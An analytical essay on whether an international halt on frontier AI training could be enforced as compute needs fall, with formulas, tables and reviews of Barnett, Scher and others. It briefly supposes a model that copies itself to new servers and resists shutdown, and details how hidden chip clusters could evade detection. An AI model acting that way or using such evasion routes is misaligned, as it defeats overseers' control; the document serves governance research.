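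In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project (2026) calculate that AI has made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. In their most aggressive forecast from less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4%. They now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, in 2027 a company will do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

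By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work. But according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026), the company's Koray Kavukcuoglu said on 29 November that AI systems helping to improve their successors had been a major factor in its recent gains.

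Both statements could be true. AI might write code much faster while the experiments still wait for chips, in which case the whole process would speed up only a little. There may also be a real difference between the two companies. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a similar split among observers. Some expect full automation and rapid acceleration, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools.

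A speed-up of 1.7 times matters more than it may seem, because yearly gains compound. If better methods had been cutting the compute needed tenfold a year, working 1.7 times as fast would cut it about 50-fold a year (10^1.7), and a threefold yearly cut would become 6.5-fold. So far there is good evidence of a speed-up this large at only one company. METR searched public records in August and found no clear acceleration elsewhere.

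AI systems that do research would also undermine the draft's methods of enforcement. Officials can interview a person, ask why an expert has changed jobs, or protect an employee who reports a crime. None of this works on copies of a model. A secret project would also need fewer human specialists, so there would be fewer potential whistleblowers.

This is one reason Scher and colleagues want a halt before AI can substantially automate its own development. METR's assessment suggests that this point may already be close. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast gains among public models too. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor inference as well as training.

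Hardware limits would still constrain AI systems doing research. Based on GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, each copy occupies roughly 3.7 H100s, so an unmonitored set of 16 H100s could run about four copies, with no chips left for experiments.

### How fast costs might fall under a halt

No study has measured how fast methods improve under a halt. The figures below are reasoned estimates, and the same evidence could support quite different ones.

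| | Yearly fall in compute needed | Plausible range | Yearly gain from hardware | Yearly fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 15 times | 5 to 50 | 1.5 times | About 22 times |
| Compute cap alone | 6 times | 3 to 15 | 1.5 times | About 9 times |
| Cap with research limits | 1.7 times | 1.1 to 4 | Little or none | Just under 2 times |

The first row starts from Ho's best guess that costs fall tenfold each year, then assumes a faster fall because of AI assistance. It doesn't assume that everyone gets Anthropic's full speed-up.

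Forethought calculated that holding training runs at a tiny size would roughly halve the pace of progress. If a cap alone did the same to a 15-fold yearly fall in costs, costs would still fall about 4-fold a year. But a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is far looser than the one in Forethought's calculation, and companies would have strong reason to move their best researchers onto methods that get more from a permitted run, so a 6-fold yearly fall seems more likely than a 4-fold one. Chips might also become cheaper for a while if the leading companies had less use for them.

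The last row assumes that the limits stop four-fifths of the research and that progress slows in proportion. If they stopped half, costs would fall by a factor of about 4 a year, and if they stopped 95%, by a factor of little more than 1.1. Unmonitored AI researchers could push the rate above that range. For the first year or two, costs might fall almost as fast as under a cap alone, because followers could keep adopting methods that the leaders had already found.

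## Whether a halt becomes unenforceable after a certain date

Even with limits on research, the computing needed for a given capability would probably keep falling. A cluster small enough to escape monitoring might eventually be able to train the kind of model a halt is meant to prevent. Barnett warned in 2025 that controls on computing could become ineffective if methods kept improving at their current pace. A short formula can be used to calculate when this would happen, but one of its inputs is unknown.

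### How long until a small cluster is enough

At 40% utilisation, the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft lets anyone keep unmonitored get through about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year:

U = 16 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

Suppose a dangerous capability takes F operations to train with today's methods, and F falls by a factor of g each year. The 16 chips can then train it in a year-long run that starts after

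T = ln(F/U) / ln(g) years

If F is 10^26 FLOP, the most that many of Anthropic's 2026 models used, the compute needed must fall 500-fold. If F is 3.8 × 10^24, the figure for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a 19-fold fall is enough.

The same formula works for one consumer graphics card. A top gaming card performs very roughly 200 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a fifth of an H100's speed. At 40% utilisation it performs 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP a year, so the compute needed has to fall 40,000-fold from 10^26 FLOP before one card could finish the training run in a year.

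The table gives T in years:

| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | 16 H100s, from 10^26 | 16 H100s, from 3.8 × 10^24 | Gaming card, from 10^26 | Gaming card, from 3.8 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 (halt with research limits) | 11.7 | 5.5 | 20 | 13.8 |
| 3 (the MIRI draft's assumption) | 5.7 | 2.7 | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| 6 (halt with a compute cap alone) | 3.5 | 1.6 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| 10 (Ho's best guess) | 2.7 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
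| 20 (Scher's forecast) | 2.1 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 60 (Scher's highest estimate) | 1.5 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

If the compute needed falls 10- to 20-fold a year, the 16-chip limit stops protecting against a 10^26 model in two to three years. Limits on research would slow that fall to 1.7-fold a year and extend the protection to nearly 12 years, but 1.7 is a reasoned guess. The plausible range runs from 1.1-fold, which gives 65 years, to 4-fold, which gives 4.5.

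The starting date of a halt matters a great deal because, without one, the compute needed might fall about 15-fold a year. At that rate, one year of delay would use up as much of the margin as five years under a halt that limits research.

An evader could also bring these dates forward. Twenty hidden sets working together with no loss of efficiency would do so by 1.3 years if g is 10, and by 2.7 years if g is 3. Using 8-bit arithmetic and running the chips harder, as the MIRI draft assumes, would save another five to ten months.

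Faster chips change the dates for the gaming card. If such cards speed up by 36% a year, as AI chips have, the 20-year wait in the first row falls to about 13 years. The dates for the 16-H100 set stay the same, because the draft sets its limit in computing capacity.

On the other hand, the dates for a gaming card are probably too early, because the card has far too little memory to hold a large model in training. They also assume that the compute needed falls by a factor of 40,000. The 2024 study of algorithmic progress found a gain of 22,000 times over the eleven years to 2023.

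### The number nobody has

F is unknown, although the formula treats it as known. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities. The figures of 10^26 and 3.8 × 10^24 describe existing models, and a catastrophically dangerous model might take far more training.

Each tenfold increase in F delays the date by 4.3 years if g is 1.7, 2.1 years if g is 3, and one year if g is 10. If F is between 10^25 and 10^30 FLOP, the wait for a set of 16 H100s is 1.7 to 6.7 years with g at 10, and 7 to 29 years with g at 1.7. Better measurements of g would narrow the dates within each of these ranges, but they wouldn't establish whether F is 10^25 or 10^30.

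The largest training run with a public estimate took nearly 10^27 FLOP, and the resulting model, GPT-6 Astra, has not caused a catastrophe. This is only weak evidence that training at that scale is safe, because a model can be dangerous without causing a catastrophe itself, for instance by helping someone build another model that does.

### Barnett's account of how governments could lose the option

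Barnett's *The Closing Window* (August 2026) defines "catastrophically dangerous" AI broadly. The term covers any system that can directly cause catastrophic harm or substantially help to develop one that does, and any system that someone could modify to do either. Barnett reasons that a rule permitting any such system may fail to preserve the option of restraint, because the system's owners could use it to produce a more dangerous one.

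Barnett regards the systems that existed in August as outside this definition and would let people keep running them. That judgement already looks less secure, because in an October assessment METR tentatively credited AI with most of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic. Whether that counts as "substantial" help depends on the threshold one uses.

The paper lists 15 developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI, in four groups, and rates how hard each would be to undo:

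| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Owners subvert chip monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | – |
| Training thresholds | – | Distributed training improves; research restrictions fail | Methods keep improving; new paradigms or heavy inference bypass thresholds |
| Dangerous models | – | – | Someone develops one; someone releases one; one spreads by itself |
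| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse verification; deterrence is too weak | Society comes to depend on AI; geopolitics shifts | – |

All five entries in the last column involve a method or a model's parameters, which people can copy at almost no cost. Most of the political failures are easier to undo. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

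The developments also make one another worse. Untracked chips, for example, make better algorithms more dangerous because there is more hidden hardware to run them on. Several of the developments would require more intrusive inspections, which more states would then refuse.

A dangerous model would cause problems even if its developer never released it, because nobody could prove that all the copies were gone. Ordinary training spreads copies across many chips and saves intermediate versions. A developer might also secretly extract the parameters from its own secure hardware, which would be much easier for it than for an outsider. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and thinks the developer would have to remain under surveillance, which might begin too late.

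Publishing the model's parameters would be even worse. Barnett thinks a dangerous model could very likely run on an unmonitored cluster, and governments would then be effectively unable to stop people from using it. A model that could copy itself to new servers and resist being shut down would be even harder to stop. A RAND study of this case considered setting off electromagnetic pulses at high altitude or shutting down the global internet. Barnett doubts that even these measures would be enough, partly because some data centres are shielded.

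The paper gives no deadline. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict a model's abilities before training it, or how to tell whether a system could drive dangerous research by itself. Barnett concludes that people may recognise a point of no return only after passing it, and recommends acting early.

This is a persuasive argument against waiting for a clear signal. It is less helpful in deciding how much to sacrifice, because the same uncertainty would have justified acting in 2020 and would justify it again in 2035. The case for acting now has to be based on the trends Barnett describes, such as the spread of hardware and companies' efforts to automate AI research.

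### From costly to impossible

Falling costs make a halt harder to enforce long before they make enforcement impossible. As long as governments can still find violators in time, they can compensate with more money, more inspectors and more intrusive monitoring. Enforcement fails when someone can train a dangerous model with little risk of discovery.

*How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten, looks for each enforcement policy's "enforcement breaking point", the size of training run at which the policy stops working. They divide enforcement into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones, and finding hidden ones, and conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail first.

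Large sites are the easiest to find. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers, though the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States only about 3% of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a small building looks unusual from above. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones.

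A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning, and its electricity use is similar to that of a mid-sized business, of which there are millions. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records, informants and searches, and a small site leaves less evidence of every kind.

The smallest cluster that satellites can detect is already close in size to the clusters a halt must cover. About 8,000 H100s running for a year can perform 10^26 operations. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, the same capability will take 800 chips after one year and 80 after two.

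These limits assume nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. They expect that around a million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in Epoch AI's data would remain unaccounted for after a thorough search of public records. But they rely on a single open-source study for the 10,000-chip limit, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

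The other two jobs get harder more slowly. Inspectors at a known site can monitor every chip, or cut the power if they can't tell what the chips are doing. This works just as well when a dangerous run needs only a few chips, but it costs more because inspectors must cover more sites. Tracking new chips also stays feasible while production depends on a few factories. Small secret factories might eventually become practical, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect them to be easier to find than the small clusters that would matter by then.

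If governments track every new chip, the hidden stock stops growing, so they have to find it only once. The hidden chips also wear out, and Scher and colleagues estimate that an AI chip typically lasts only a few years. If g is 10, better methods would make small clusters dangerous before the chips wore out, but if g is 1.7, many of the chips might fail first. Slower research therefore gives governments a much better chance of finding the hidden chips in time, provided that smugglers don't replace the ones that fail.

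Lowering the limit on unmonitored sets would help only for a while. Scher and colleagues suggest that it might have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents, but halving the limit delays the problem by less than four months if g is 10 and about 16 months if g is 1.7.

Monitoring inference is harder still. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's parameters inside one very secure data centre and watching that site closely, but this can't work once people have downloaded the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that capable inference needs less computing as methods improve, so a monitor that looks for today's level of use will miss evaders who later need less. Barnett expects that containing a dangerous model at this stage may be prohibitively difficult.

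Barnett thinks compute-based controls would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. A halt might become unacceptable before it became impossible, because enforcing it could require monitoring home computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if governments could do it. People would disagree about when a halt became unacceptable, depending on how much they value privacy.

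### The dispute over a deadline

Some writers think governments still have many years. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes an AI Futures Project proposal under which the United States and China would jointly control the supply of chips and put nearly all existing ones in sites that both could audit. The project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that a secret effort using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

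If each of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's data equalled an H100, the hidden 1.5% would still be about 300,000 chips. In 90 days they could perform 9 × 10^26 operations, nearly as many as it took to train GPT-6 Astra. The project's estimate of a decade is for reaching an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The estimate therefore depends on an intelligence explosion requiring much more computation than one training run of today's largest size, and on keeping better methods from reaching the secret effort.

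Alexander accepts that agreements between states that don't trust each other "become impossible" once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers. Cheap measures could delay that point, but preventing it entirely might take controls that seem authoritarian or a general slowdown of the economy. Alexander therefore wants to get the benefits of an agreement within a decade or two, before it collapses for technical or diplomatic reasons.

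In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, an agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, described the plan as a proposal and not a prediction in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

Readers of the scenario disagreed about what limits on chips could achieve alone. One estimated that heavy restrictions on supply would in many cases gain 15 to 30 years, even if research continued at a slower pace. Another feared that researchers would publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, after which it would almost certainly be too late. That reader wanted governments to stop researchers from sharing discoveries. A co-author of the scenario saw some merit in this but warned that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks.

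The two readers disagree mainly about whether large gains will keep depending on large training runs. If so, restricting chips slows both the search for better methods and their use.

Other critics doubt that governments could set up such a system in time. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan requires about 99% of the world's AI computing to be declared and refitted within roughly three years. By the project's own account, many of the necessary verification systems don't exist, and core work on them has not started or is not on track. Rival states would also have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring hardware and the rules for settling disputes.

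Friedman's objection suggests a second date, the earliest at which governments could verify a halt. If building the verification system takes four years and small clusters become dangerous in three, the halt will already be unenforceable when the system is ready. Scher and Thiergart also found that most verification methods need years of research. But they think physical inspections can often replace missing technology, so governments with enough political will could begin sooner.

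Several arguments support the view that a halt is already unenforceable. Amodei considers a halt infeasible, though mainly because of international rivalry. If today's best models already meet Barnett's definition, one of the almost irreversible steps has happened. Open-weight models trail the best released models by six to ten months, so the public could have models of similar ability within a year. But only a few companies have the best models now, and governments could still monitor how those companies use them.

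A national pause would be much easier to start. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, argues that the US government could already slow US AI companies with almost no preparation. For instance, the government could require them to use all their computing power to serve customers, and could send auditors to check. That would stop frontier training at those companies, though their engineers could still look for ways to run models more efficiently. The requirement would not bind foreign developers or hidden clusters, which create the technical deadline.

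Another objection is that governments would be setting limits too early. The AI researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly, and calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail". The white paper *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that regulators revise thresholds quickly and set them using capability tests. This answers the objection to fixed thresholds, but a revised limit works only if inspectors can find clusters of the new size.

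Limits would also give governments a lot of power. Scher and colleagues admit that authorities could abuse centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers. They reply that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps leaving one to ten people in control of it. As safeguards, they propose narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control. Their reply should persuade only people who think superintelligence is likely without a halt. Anyone who doubts that would be accepting surveillance now to prevent something that may never happen.

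The design of a rule also affects how easily a government can abuse it. The AI Futures Project notes that a limit on computing could apply equally to every frontier company, while a system based on judging each company's risk might let a government punish a company it dislikes.

### What keeping the option open would cost

Barnett recommends measures far short of a halt. They would let governments restrain AI later if they chose to, and Barnett expects them to impose "relatively small costs today" but does not quantify those costs.

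Governments would first find existing stockpiles of chips and crack down on smuggling. New chips would work only if they securely reported their location. Barnett also suggests restricting direct chip sales to small buyers and steering these buyers towards renting computing power remotely, which would keep the hardware in a few large data centres. Small firms and universities would still have access to chips but would lose some independence and privacy.

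To keep chip production concentrated, governments would allow exports of manufacturing equipment only to countries likely to accept future inspections. Countries that wanted their own chip industry would bear most of the burden. Governments would also fund technology that can distinguish training from inference and withstand attacks by states, since existing versions are mostly prototypes.

The fourth recommendation is to track what AI systems can do. Developers would have to report their models' abilities, their safety incidents and their stocks of hardware. Governments might also place permanent inspectors inside the companies, as the United States does at nuclear power plants. Finally, the United States and China would exchange information about their large data centres and the progress of their most capable systems, to build the trust that inspections would need.

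Most of these measures would be useful even if F were very large, because governments could also use them to slow AI down or enforce safety rules. They would help less if F were small, because tracking chips doesn't stop methods from improving and none of the five recommendations restricts research. If governments adopted all five and waited several years, they might know where nearly every large cluster was and still be unable to stop someone training a dangerous model on a small one.
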